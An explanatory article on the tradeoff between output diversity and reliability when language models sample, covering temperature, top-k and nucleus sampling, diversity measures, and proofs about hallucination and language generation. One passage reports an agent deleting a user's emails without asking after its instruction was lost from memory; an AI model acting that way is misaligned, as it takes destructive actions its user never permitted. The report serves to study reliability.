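# The tradeoff between diversity and reliability when generative models sample

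## How generative models sample, and what diversity and reliability mean

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or other material after training on many examples. Most generative models work partly by chance. A chatbot asked the same question twice will usually give two different answers, because the software draws each piece of the answer at random from a weighted list of options. Developers can reduce the amount of chance to make the answers more alike, sometimes word for word, or increase it to make them more varied. Past some point, increasing it also makes more of the answers wrong, off the subject or gibberish.

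Researchers call the tradeoff between diversity and reliability the quality–diversity tradeoff. How much it matters depends on the use. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) contrasts factual questions, which call for precision and the same answer every time, with storytelling, which calls for surprise. A novelist who asks for thirty plot ideas can throw away twenty bad ones, but a nurse who asks for a dose needs that one answer to be right. The tradeoff is easy to see in everyday use. Whether it is unavoidable is much harder to establish, and depends on how sampling works and how one defines diversity and reliability.

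### How a language model draws its next token

Language models generate text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from all the tokens before it. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, describe this left-to-right scheme as the common one. To generate text, the model takes in the prompt and any text generated so far, then computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The simplest version of this loop, which *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) calls ancestral sampling, runs until it draws a special token that marks the end. It never revises earlier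 tokens, so a bad token stays in the text from which the model computes the next one.

The formula is the softmax function, here with the temperature T built in:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The score of token i is zᵢ and its probability is pᵢ. The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. Only differences between scores matter, so a token that outscores another by d points is exp(d/T) times as probable. A lead of 2 points means odds of about 7 to 1 at temperature 1, about 55 to 1 at temperature 0.5, and under 4 to 1 at temperature 1.5. Temperature 1 leaves the model's probabilities as they are, lower values sharpen them, and higher values flatten them. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2024) gives 0 to 2 as the typical range. At 0 the formula would divide by zero,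 so the software always takes the token with the highest score instead, a method called greedy decoding that involves no chance.

Greedy decoding is not always the best choice because the most probable text is often poor. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, a small model by today's standards, the opening of a mock news story about unicorns in the Andes. They first used beam search, a relative of greedy decoding that tracks several candidate continuations and returns the one with the highest total probability. The output repeated the name of Mexico's national university over and over. They then sampled from the model's full distribution, which avoided the repetition but produced an incoherent passage about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros".

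### A worked example

A simple example shows where the nonsense comes from. At one step, the leading token has a score of 5, three good alternatives score 3 each, and 1,000 bad tokens, any of which would spoil the sentence, score −5 each. At temperature 1, the leading token's weight is exp(5), about 148.4. The alternatives together weigh 3 × exp(3), about 60.3, and the bad tokens together weigh 1,000 × exp(−5), about 6.7. Dividing each weight by the total of 215.4 gives the middle row of the table. The other two rows come from the same calculation after dividing the scores by 0.5 and by 1.5.

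| Temperature | Leader | Three alternatives together | 1,000 bad tokens together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94.8% | 5.2% | almost 0% |
| 1 | 68.9% | 28.0% | 3.1% |
| 1.5 | 32.6% | 25.8% | 41.5% |

Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 looks like a decent tradeoff. The good alternatives come up more than five times as often, and the chance of a bad token is 3.1%. Raising it from 1 to 1.5 is a terrible tradeoff, because the probability of the most likely token falls by 36 percentage points and all of that goes to bad tokens. The combined probability of the good alternatives even falls slightly. Each bad token is still about 200 times less probable than each good alternative, but there are a thousand bad tokens.

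Distributions over real vocabularies have this shape in a more extreme form. Holtzman and colleagues call the low end the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that each have a small probability but together carry too much weight. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) plots one generation step of a recent model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and shows a very sharp peak followed by a heavy tail in which valid and invalid tokens are mixed. Good and bad tokens are easier to separate in the example above, since all four good tokens outscore every bad one.

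Longer outputs are also more likely to contain a bad token. Suppose that each step of a 20-token output carries the same independent 3.1% risk. The chance that the output has no bad tokens is then 0.969 to the 20th power, or about 53%. At temperature 1.5, only about one output in 46,000 would have none, while at 0.5 only about one in 25,000 would have any. In real text the risk varies from step to step, because often only one continuation makes sense and the model puts nearly all the probability on it. A model can also sometimes recover from an odd word. Still, small risks per token add up over a long output, so a setting that seems harmless for a short answer may not be harmless for a long one.

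### Cutting off the tail

One remedy is to exclude the least probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales in the same way. Holtzman and colleagues proposed it because no fixed k suits every context. A small k makes the text bland when dozens or hundreds of next words would be suitable. When only one or two would be, a large k lets in unsuitable words and, through the rescaling, makes them more probable than before. The set that top-p keeps gets smaller as the model becomes more confident, and usually holds between one and a thousand tokens.

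In the worked example at temperature 1, top-k with k = 4 keeps every good token and removes every bad one. Top-p with p = 0.95 does the same, because the first three tokens hold 87.5% of the probability and the first four hold 96.9%. But k = 2 would remove two good tokens, and k = 50 would keep 46 bad ones. The order of operations also matters. If the software flattens the distribution with a temperature of 1.5 before applying top-p at 0.95, it takes many more tokens to reach 95% of the probability, and about 880 of the 1,000 bad tokens survive. Real models also rank good and bad tokens less neatly than the example does, which limits how well any cutoff can separate them.

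### Diversity is a different thing from novelty

Diversity is how much the outputs for one prompt differ from one another, so it applies only to a set of outputs. Novelty is how far an output departs from what already exists, such as the training data or the answers most people would give, and even a single poem can be very novel.

Output can be diverse without being novel, and novel without being diverse. A program that recites a different well-known proverb each time has high diversity and no novelty, while one that keeps printing the same original sentence has novelty but no diversity. Raising the temperature directly increases diversity, but it may not increase novelty. Peeperkorn and colleagues, who define novelty as dissimilarity to existing examples of the same class, found only a weak link between temperature and novelty when they had a model write stories.

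Diversity itself can mean several things. Estève and colleagues reviewed 188 research papers that measure it and found about 80 measures under more than 100 names, with some measures sharing a name and others having several. They organize these measures using three dimensions from the cross-disciplinary work of Stirling (2007). Variety is the number of categories present, balance is how evenly the items are spread across them, and disparity is how different the categories are from each other. Suppose a user repeatedly asks a chatbot to name a city. If it names fifty cities but nine in ten answers are Paris, the answers have variety but little balance. If it names fifty suburbs of Paris equally often, the answers have variety and balance but little disparity. Lack of balance seems to be the usual complaint about language models. Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that when they asked GPT-5.5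 for a random city in the world, it repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile", which is a valid answer. Yet measures of balance alone are almost absent from the literature, with three cases among the 188 papers.

The common measures of diversity are crude. Distinct-n divides the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) by the total number of words. Self-BLEU averages the word overlap between each output and the others, using a score originally designed to grade machine translation, and lower values mean more diversity. Embedding distance uses a second model to turn each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and reports the average distance between the lists. All of these measures can overstate diversity. Ten paraphrases of one joke look more varied than they are, and gibberish scores as highly diverse on measures of word overlap because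 it repeats almost nothing.

Counting distinct meanings is meant to fix the first fault. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) treat two outputs as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A story with the same plot and new character names therefore counts as the same story. They labelled 1,100 pairs of outputs by hand, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them, and found that it agreed with the human labels on 79% of the remaining 100. The classifier then sorts a batch of outputs into groups, and the number of groups is the score. Despite its name, the benchmark measures diversity in the sense used here, because it compares a model's outputs only with each other. Since the classifier agreed with the human labels only 79% of the time, a small difference between two models' scores shouldn't carry much weight.

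### Quality, validity and reliability

Quality is how well an output meets the standard of its task. A human judge or another model may rate it. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model, a program that learned from human preferences to score each answer. For tasks where an output is either acceptable or not, such as naming a US state, a simpler measure called validity is enough. Validity is the probability that an output is acceptable.

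Reliability is how predictable the quality is from one output to the next. Average quality doesn't capture this, so one also has to look at the failure rate and the spread. Suppose every output of sampler A scores 7 out of 10, while sampler B scores 10 on seven outputs out of ten and 0 on the other three. Both average 7, but if anything under 5 counts as a failure, A never fails and B fails 30% of the time. B is clearly better for someone who can generate ten outputs and keep the best, but it is dangerous for someone who will act on the first output without checking it.

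In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. They run each task several times, compute the share p of runs that succeed, and average (2p − 1)² over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the other half scores 1, while one that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0. Both are 50% accurate, but only the first lets users learn which tasks to delegate to it. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, the researchers found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Their concept of reliability is broader than the one needed for sampling, because it also covers how agents handle rephrased instructions and faulty tools, and how much harm their failures do. They deliberately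 leave the harm measure out of the overall score, because a system that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would have an excellent average.

Part of their consistency score measures whether an agent takes the same steps each time, which they acknowledge may be less desirable in open-ended creative work. Outputs can be reliably good without being similar. For example, thirty different jokes that are all funny would be both diverse and reliable. If diversity and reliability conflict, the cause must be how the models and sampling methods work, not the definitions.

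### The frontier

To see whether diversity and quality conflict, one can plot every setting of a sampler as a point, with diversity on one axis and quality on the other. Some settings are worse than another on both measures, so there is no reason to use them. The remaining settings form the frontier, where neither diversity nor quality can rise unless the other falls. *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* (2020) is an early example of this approach. It sweeps finely through the settings of each sampling algorithm and scores each setting on both measures. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) expresses the same idea as an equation, in which quality is the average human judgement, diversity is the entropy of the model's distribution (a standard measure of how spread out probabilities are), and a weight λ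 expresses how much diversity is worth on the task.

Zhang and colleagues combine diversity and reliability into one number instead. Their formula assumes that after each answer the user asks for another with probability 0.8, and it gives no credit for an answer that repeats an earlier one. With ten outputs per prompt, ten copies of a perfect answer score about 2.2 out of 10, while ten distinct answers rated 5 out of 10 each score 5. A single number makes it easy to rank models, but it includes a judgement about how patient users are, which a frontier leaves to the reader.

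The worked example has a frontier too. Banayeeanzade and colleagues define diversity as exp(H) divided by the number of valid outputs, where H is the entropy, −Σ p ln p, over the valid outputs alone. The quantity exp(H) is an effective number of options. Four equally probable tokens count as four, and four tokens of which one nearly always wins count as little more than one. Applied to the four good tokens, this gives:

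| Setting | Validity | Diversity among good tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | almost 100% | 0.32 |
| Temperature 1 | 96.9% | 0.63 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 58.5% | 0.81 |
| Temperature 1.5, keeping only the top 4 tokens | 100% | 0.81 |

The first three rows show a tradeoff between diversity and validity. The last row matches or beats all of them on both measures, and at a still higher temperature its diversity would approach 1 with no loss of validity. It avoids the tradeoff because the scores rank every good token above every bad one, and because whoever chose the cutoff knew that exactly four tokens were good. The tradeoff would return without that knowledge, or if some bad tokens scored higher than good ones.

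A method said to "improve diversity" may only move the sampler along the frontier, which anyone can do by raising the temperature, or it may push the frontier outward, which is much more valuable. Comparing two methods at one setting each can't show which has happened. Banayeeanzade and colleagues warn that different methods do best at different temperatures, so a fair comparison has to sweep both the temperature and each method's own setting. A frontier that uses average quality also doesn't show the failure rate, and samplers A and B would sit at the same height on it.

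### A small case of a larger conflict

The same tension appears on a much bigger scale in open-ended search, which uses algorithms that keep producing new things without a fixed target, as biological evolution does. In one early system, Tierra, self-copying programs competed for computer memory, and evolution produced parasites and then parasites of the parasites, none of which anyone had specified. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) ask whether anyone can constrain such a search so that its products are safe without losing the inventiveness that was the reason for running it.

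Ecoffet and colleagues worry about open-ended search because the designer influences it only indirectly. In ordinary machine learning the designer states a goal and the algorithm optimises for it, but in open-ended search the designer sets up incentives and an environment, much as a regulator does for an economy. Small changes at the start may have large and unforeseeable effects later. They compare two imaginary societies pursuing the same technology. One lets scientists study and publish anything and may stumble on new weapons along the way, while the other has a central agency that controls all research and may never get the technology. They say the existing evidence is inconclusive and don't claim to know whether the conflict has a good resolution.

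Temperature controls diversity only indirectly. Raising it makes unusual outputs more likely but doesn't control which ones appear. In the worked example, the same temperature setting affects the probability of both the good alternatives and the bad tokens.

Unlike an open-ended system, a generative model has a fixed distribution of outputs for a given prompt and settings, so anyone can sample from it repeatedly. If 30 of 1,000 outputs are failures, the failure rate is 3%, give or take about one percentage point, and it stays the same until someone changes the model. An open-ended system keeps changing what it can produce, so a failure rate measured yesterday may no longer apply. For this reason, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, treat safety as a property that varies over time, because an output that passes a check today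 may not represent the risks of later, stranger ones. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest an experiment that comes closest to repeated sampling, in which researchers run the search for a while, copy it, continue the copies with different random seeds, and see how far apart they end up. This would measure how much depends on chance after the split, but only for one starting point, and it would require many long runs.

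*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended for an observer if its products are both novel and learnable. Products are novel in this sense if, however much the observer has seen, there are still less predictable ones to come, whether or not they depart from existing work. They are learnable if seeing more past products makes future ones easier to predict. A television showing random noise isn't open-ended, because although every frame differs from the last, the observer has nothing left to discover after learning that it is all noise. A sampler at a very high temperature is much like that television. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a model with fixed training data isn't open-ended for any observer who can model those data, however varied its outputs look.

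They add that developers periodically retrain their models on new data, some of it from the models' own use, so the distribution changes over the years. They also note that outputs depend on the context, which can change even when the model doesn't. Sheth and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to ask its user before acting on an email inbox. During a long run, the software compressed the agent's working memory and dropped that instruction, and the agent began deleting emails. A failure rate measured in tests with the instruction in place would have been accurate for those conditions, but it would not have applied to the run once the instruction was gone.

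## What mathematical proofs say about novelty and error

If a model makes more mistakes as its outputs become more varied, the problem may be specific to that model. A proof can show that better models would face the same tradeoff, but only if they meet the proof's assumptions. The proofs below define novelty and error differently, and how far each result applies to real models depends largely on those definitions.

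### A limit on surprise

Varshney (2019), in *Mathematical limit theorems for computational creativity*, asked how novel an idea can be if it must also be good. The setting is combinatorial creativity, in which new things come from combining existing elements, as a cook combines ingredients. The creator starts from an inspiration set, meaning the collection of works already known, and adds a new one. Varshney's main measure of novelty is Bayesian surprise, which is how much the new work changes the statistical distribution of the collection. If P is the distribution before the addition and Q the distribution after it, the surprise is the relative entropy between them:

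D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

Suppose a cook knows ten recipes, five of them for tomato soup. A sixth tomato soup barely changes the collection, so its surprise is only about 0.004 (using natural logarithms). A dish of a kind the cook has never seen has a surprise of 0.095, about 23 times as much. The order of P and Q matters because swapping them would give any completely new dish infinite surprise. *A Big Data Approach to Computational Creativity* (2013), which used the same kind of measure for recipes, warns that handling elements never seen before is critical because the goal is to create completely new things.

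Varshney then adds a quality requirement and finds that the limit on novelty resembles the capacity–cost relationship from information theory. That relationship gives the most information that can be sent through a noisy channel when the signals can use only a limited average amount of some resource, such as electrical power. The resemblance makes sense because the amount of information sent is itself an average of relative entropies. A stricter quality requirement can never raise the maximum novelty, just as reducing a transmitter's power can never raise the maximum amount of information it can send.

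Whether a minimum average quality lowers the maximum average surprise depends on the domain. Suppose a cook can make only two dishes, a familiar one with quality 9 and surprise 1, and a strange one with quality 3 and surprise 5. If quality must average 9, the cook can serve only the familiar dish, so the average surprise is 1. If quality must average only 6, the cook can alternate the dishes and raise the average surprise to 3. But if the strange dish also had quality 9, neither requirement would reduce surprise. The size of the tradeoff in cooking, fiction or chemistry can't be known until someone measures how quality and surprise are related in that domain.

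One such measurement comes from *CreativityNeuro* (2026), which tests a way of steering a language model towards more original answers. In the model's unsteered answers to a task about unusual uses for objects, usefulness had a correlation of −0.49 with originality and −0.64 with surprise. *CreativityNeuro* presents this as what Varshney's theorem predicts. I don't think the theorem strictly predicts it, because a limit on the best achievable answers doesn't determine the correlation among ordinary answers that fall short of it. The correlations do suggest that this model's more original or surprising answers tend to be less useful on this task.

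Varshney also found that the maturity of a field affects the limit. In the recipe example, if the cook knows 1,000 recipes instead of ten, even a completely new kind of dish has a surprise of only 0.001. *Towards Defining, Measuring, and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications* (2026) objects to measures of this type because, with enough prior knowledge, every new work seems to change almost nothing. It proposes instead measuring how improbable the work was beforehand, or how far it lies from what an observer predicted. The objection is fair for the absolute size of the surprise, but the measure can still rank works by how surprising they are. If half of the 1,000 recipes are tomato soups, one more tomato soup has about a two-thousandth of the surprise of a new kind of dish.

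### Why a calibrated model makes up facts

Varshney treats quality as a matter of degree, whereas Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied statements that are either true or false. They proved a minimum rate at which certain models must produce false ones. Their assumptions are very favourable to the model: the training data are a random sample of documents, each containing at most one fact and no errors. The model then generates text without a prompt.

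The result concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as a stranger's birthday or what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday. The missing mass is the probability that the next fact drawn from the source is absent from the training data. Nobody can observe it directly, but a standard estimate is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once.

For example, suppose a source mentions the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often. After 1,600 random mentions, about 800 people will have come up at least once, and about 320 of them exactly once. The estimate is 320 divided by 1,600, or 20%. The true missing mass is also about 20%, since about 200 of the 1,000 people have not come up.

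In this proof, a model is calibrated if, for any probability z, all the facts and falsehoods it generates with probability z occur in the source with probability z on average. Kalai and Vempala apply this to pieces of information rather than tokens because the same fact can be worded in many ways. Old models that chose each word based on the previous two were calibrated for tokens but still wrote gibberish.

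The bound is:

hallucination rate ≥ missing mass − miscalibration − a small term

The small term shrinks as the training set grows and as false statements outnumber true ones. The inequality holds for at least 99% of possible training sets if no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others.

If 20% of the source's probability is on statements absent from the training data (the missing mass), a calibrated model must also put roughly 20% of its probability on such statements. The training data doesn't show which of them are true. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of the 20% goes to false dates. The table ignores the small term and shows what happens as the model moves away from calibration.

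| Model | Miscalibration | Minimum hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0 points | 20% |
| Leans somewhat towards facts it has seen | 5 points | 15% |
| Only repeats facts it has seen | 20 points | 0% |

The model in the last row puts all its probability on statements that make up only 80% of the source, which accounts for the 20 points. These figures are minimums, and a bad model can do much worse. For example, a model that gives every possible statement the same probability is perfectly calibrated in this sense, but nearly everything it generates is false. Still, the bound can't be much higher for calibrated models in general, because Kalai and Vempala also show that some nearly calibrated models do about as well as the missing mass allows.

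The rate varies greatly with the type of fact. If half of all posts about people's lunches appear only once, a calibrated model should make up about half of the lunches it writes about. Calibration doesn't require a model to invent titles of books and articles, because most titles appear in many places, or to get sums wrong, because arithmetic follows rules. Models still make both kinds of error, but this theorem doesn't explain them. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause of the invented titles.

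Lowering the temperature is one way to give up calibration. In the birthday example, the calibrated model gives each of the 800 known facts a probability of 0.1% and spreads the other 20% over the 73,000 possible birthdays of the 200 unknown people. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to whole statements would square each probability and rescale, cutting the share of unseen statements from 20% to about 0.07%. (Real samplers apply the temperature token by token, so the numbers are only illustrative.) False birthdays almost disappear, and so do correct guesses about the unknown people. Little is lost, because even the calibrated model would produce a true unseen birthday only about once in 1,800 outputs.

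### Giving up calibration isn't enough

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that bad calibration does not cure hallucination, although the table might suggest that it does. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements outside its training data. A hallucinating model must innovate, because the training data in this setting contain only true statements. Their main result is that a model that innovates almost always hallucinates too.

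The proof is short and does not use calibration. Suppose that the source contains at most K true statements and that |U| statements are missing from the training data, where |U| is far larger than K. Suppose also that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. At most K of the unseen statements are true, so each has at most a K/|U| chance of being true. Any unseen statement the model generates is therefore false, and so a hallucination, with probability at least 1 − K/|U|.

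Das and Srivastava also prove how often this must happen. Writing g(U) for the innovation rate, they show that with probability at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ g(U) × (1 − K / (δ|U|))

With 1,000 true statements, ten million unseen ones and an innovation rate of 5%, the hallucination rate is at least 4.95% with 99% confidence, so practically everything new is false. A second, much weaker bound guarantees a rate of at least 0.005% in the same example, but with 99.99% confidence. The argument is that if a model spreads its guesses over many unseen statements, most of those are false, and if it concentrates them on one, that one is almost certainly false.

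More data alone won't fix this. A larger training set leaves fewer facts unseen, but it doesn't help the model distinguish true from false among the statements it still hasn't seen. The model in the last row of the table avoids errors because it never produces anything new, and its bad calibration is only a side effect. A model that put 20% of its probability on one invented birthday would also be badly calibrated, but it would hallucinate just as much as the calibrated one.

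Taken literally, the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true already fails for birthdays. A wrong date for one of the 800 known people is certainly false, because the training data give the right one, whereas each possible date for an unknown person has a 1 in 365 chance of being true. If a model guessed only about the unknown people, its guesses would be about five times as likely to be true as the average unseen statement, but they would still be wrong 364 times out of 365. Both papers allow for this by relaxing the assumption, so that the likeliest unseen statement may be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one, and K in the bound above becomes rK. Here r is about 5, which has little effect on the bound because false statements are so numerous.

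The assumption fails completely when the unseen truths follow a pattern. A model that has learned to add can pick the right answer to a new sum out of thousands of wrong ones, so r becomes very large and the bound becomes useless. Many of the new outputs people want from a model partly follow a pattern too. A new program has to follow the rules of its language, and a new proof has to follow the rules of logic. A model that has learned those rules is much more likely to be right than one guessing a stranger's birthday, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that most of its new outputs will be bad.

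In this framework, a statement counts as a "hallucination" if the source distribution gives it zero probability, whether or not it is true. If the source is Wikipedia, a true sentence that Wikipedia doesn't contain is a hallucination. If the source is all existing poetry, every new poem is a hallucination, however good it is. Novelty, in the sense of departing from what already exists, therefore leads to hallucination more or less by definition, so the theorem can't be evidence that novel poems are bad.

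Das and Srivastava tested the result in two small experiments with n-gram models, which choose each word based only on the previous few. The first used 10,000 made-up personal records, each with details such as name, date of birth, birthplace and job. Every new record the models generated was false, which is unsurprising for random data.

The second is a better test because new outputs could count as good. The researchers trained models on 2,350 short customer reviews to generate each word from the previous one to six words. To check whether each generated text could be a review, they labelled about 900 texts by hand and also asked four language models. For every judge, the share of texts that failed closely followed the share that were new.

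That result agrees with the theorem's conclusion despite violating its assumptions, which is some evidence that the conclusion holds more broadly. But n-gram models tend to write nonsense as soon as they depart from their training text, so the close match may only reflect how weak they are. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

### Saying "I don't know"

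A model doesn't have to guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe a simple program that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which are trained only to predict text. Kalai and Vempala, who both co-wrote this paper, had warned readers in an earlier one not to take its bound as a proof that hallucination is inevitable.

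The 2025 paper extends the bound to prompts and to errors of all kinds by relating generation to a simpler problem. Imagine a test set in which half of the statements are true ones from the source and half are random false ones. The model has to sort them, and it does so by accepting any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − (valid responses / erroneous responses) − δ

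Here δ measures miscalibration at that one cutoff. In the birthday example, the model correctly classifies the 80% of true statements that it has seen and misclassifies the other 20%. True statements are half of the test set, so it misclassifies 10% of the set, and doubling that gives 20%. The second term subtracts only about half a percentage point, because each birthday question has two acceptable answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates.

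A base model tends to be calibrated because ordinary training rewards it for giving high probability to the text it sees. If δ weren't zero, scaling some of the model's probabilities up or down would improve its score, and training will tend to make that adjustment if the model is flexible enough. Post-training optimizes for other objectives, so it can move the model away from calibration and teach it to abstain.

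In practice, models still guess. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Diversity is a bad sign on a question like this, because a model that had learned the date would have given the same answer every time.

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence target t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 95% sure can then expect to gain 0.5 points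 by answering, while one that is 80% sure can expect to lose one point and should abstain.

Abstaining works well for birthdays, because the model gives up one true guess and avoids 364 false ones. It is much less useful to a novelist who wants thirty plot ideas, because it produces none. Abstaining is also consistent with Das and Srivastava's result. A model that says "I don't know" instead of guessing escapes the bound because it isn't innovating, as long as that phrase appears in the training data.

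### Producing new outputs without errors

A generator that only repeats or abstains avoids errors but produces nothing new. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, ask whether a generator can keep producing outputs that are both new and valid. In their game, an opponent secretly chooses a "language", meaning an infinite set of valid strings, from a list of candidates. On each turn, the opponent reveals one valid string, and the generator replies with a string it hasn't seen. The opponent must eventually reveal every valid string but never tells the generator whether its replies were valid. The generator wins if it makes only a finite number of errors.

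Suppose the strings are positive whole numbers, and the valid set is either all of them or all but one. After a million turns, the opponent still hasn't revealed 17. Either 17 is invalid, or the opponent will reveal it later. If the generator treats 17 as invalid, the opponent can reveal it and start withholding another number. The opponent can also withhold 17 forever if the generator never rules it out. So no method is sure to settle on the right set. But a generator can easily win the game by never repeating a number, because at most one number is invalid and it therefore makes at most one error.

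This contrast holds generally. As Das and Srivastava recount, Gold showed in 1967 that a learner who sees only valid examples can't, in general, identify the language, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that the learner can still generate from it. Their method works for any list of candidate languages that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The generator discards every candidate that lacks a string the opponent has revealed. It then looks for candidates that lie entirely inside every surviving candidate before them on the list. Of those it has found so far, it picks the last on the list and outputs a new string from it.

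This works because the opponent will eventually reveal a string that rules out any candidate that comes before the true language and doesn't contain all of it. Once all such candidates are gone, the true language lies inside all its surviving predecessors and so qualifies. Any later candidate that qualifies must lie inside the true language, so every string the generator takes from it is valid.

The generator produces new strings forever and eventually stops making errors. This doesn't contradict the theorem about innovation, because Das and Srivastava assume that the generator has no information about strings it hasn't seen, and here the list of candidates provides some.

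The guarantee is that the number of errors is finite, but there may be no limit on it that anyone could state in advance, and the generator cannot detect when it has made its last one. A user therefore can't use the guarantee to estimate today's failure rate.

The generator may also stick to a narrow range of valid strings. If every positive whole number is valid, a generator that names only powers of two never makes an error or repeats itself, but it covers only 20 of the first million numbers. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) therefore require both consistency, meaning that the generator produces only valid strings, and breadth, meaning that it can produce every valid string it hasn't seen. In their setting, the generator sees random examples instead of ones chosen by an opponent, and both properties must hold once the sample is large enough.

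They prove that, for most collections of languages, a large class of generators cannot both avoid errors and achieve breadth. The class includes models that predict one token at a time. In the number game, a generator that can output 17 risks an error if 17 is invalid, and one that can't output it lacks breadth if 17 is valid. Avoiding both failures for every number would amount to identifying the set, which Gold's result rules out. Kalai and colleagues describe the choice as one between hallucination and mode collapse, where a model covers only part of the range of valid responses.

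Kalavasis and colleagues prove that consistency and breadth are compatible for any countable list of candidate languages if the generator also receives negative examples, which are invalid strings labelled as invalid. The generator eventually learns the status of every string, and at each step it uses the first candidate on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. Every wrong candidate ahead of the true one disagrees with it about at least one string, and is ruled out once the generator sees that string's label. After a finite number of changes, the generator has the right language and can produce all of it without errors. Das and Srivastava similarly suggest, in relation to their own theorem, that feedback on meaning may reduce hallucination while innovation continues. A program that checks outputs could provide such feedback.

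I find this the most useful of the impossibility results because it identifies what is missing. Valid examples never show a generator which outputs are invalid. Real feedback may not be good enough to fill that gap, because the proof requires every string to be labeled correctly eventually, and nobody can do that for essays or jokes.

Even without negative examples, a generator can combine reliability with some breadth if breadth is measured differently. Kalavasis and colleagues require the generator to be able to produce every valid string at a single point in the game. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, instead count everything it produces over the whole game. They list the valid strings in a fixed order and define density as the share of the first N that the generator eventually outputs, as N grows. For example, the powers of two have a density of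 zero among the whole numbers. Kleinberg and Wei show that a generator can always achieve a density above zero while making only finitely many errors, and later work raised the guaranteed density to one half.

No generator can guarantee more than half of the language, because the opponent can spend nearly all its turns revealing the earliest valid string that neither side has used. The two sides take turns, so by the time they have used up the first N strings, the opponent has taken about half of them or more. The generator gets no credit for repeating those strings. The half it misses therefore consists of strings it has already seen, which is much less worrying than if it ignored half of the language.

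A guarantee about the whole game can still allow very long waits. Ganju and colleagues (May 2026) therefore study timely coverage, and prove that it requires some errors but that the error rate can fall towards zero. For example, suppose that every valid number n must appear by turn 2ⁿ. If the opponent withholds 17 until just before its deadline, the generator must either name 17, which may be invalid, or risk missing the deadline if 17 is valid.

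The generator can gamble once on each number n, by naming it on turn 2ⁿ if neither side has used it, and play safely on all other turns. This strategy meets every deadline, whatever the valid set is. In the first million turns it gambles at most 19 times, which adds at most 19 errors to the finite number that safe play allows. With a tighter deadline, such as turn 2n for each number n, the same strategy might gamble on half of its turns.

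## Experiments that change only the temperature

The proofs don't show how much quality a real model loses as its outputs become more novel or more diverse. The simplest way to measure this is a temperature sweep, in which researchers keep the model and prompt fixed, generate outputs at several temperatures and score them. The results of the 2024 sweeps seemed to conflict. In one, stories written at higher temperatures were slightly more novel and slightly harder to follow. In another, accuracy on exam questions did not change significantly between temperatures of 0 and 1. Later sweeps explain most of the difference.

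### Stories, poems and improvised tools

Peeperkorn and colleagues gave Llama 2-Chat 70B the prompt "Write a story." at seven temperatures from 0.001 to 2. Thirty-six people, most of whom had little experience writing or reviewing fiction, each rated five of the resulting 31 stories on five-point scales. They judged novelty by comparing each story with the one that greedy decoding produces.

For each increase of 1 in temperature, the novelty rating rose by about 0.31 points and the difficulty of following the story rose by about 0.24. Going from 0 to 2 would add about 0.6 points of novelty and 0.5 points of difficulty. Both estimates are uncertain. The 95% interval for novelty runs from about 0.04 to 0.58, and the one for difficulty starts at about zero. The raters also agreed with each other less on novelty than on anything else. Temperature had no significant effect on how typical the stories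 were, or on how well their sentences and events fitted together.

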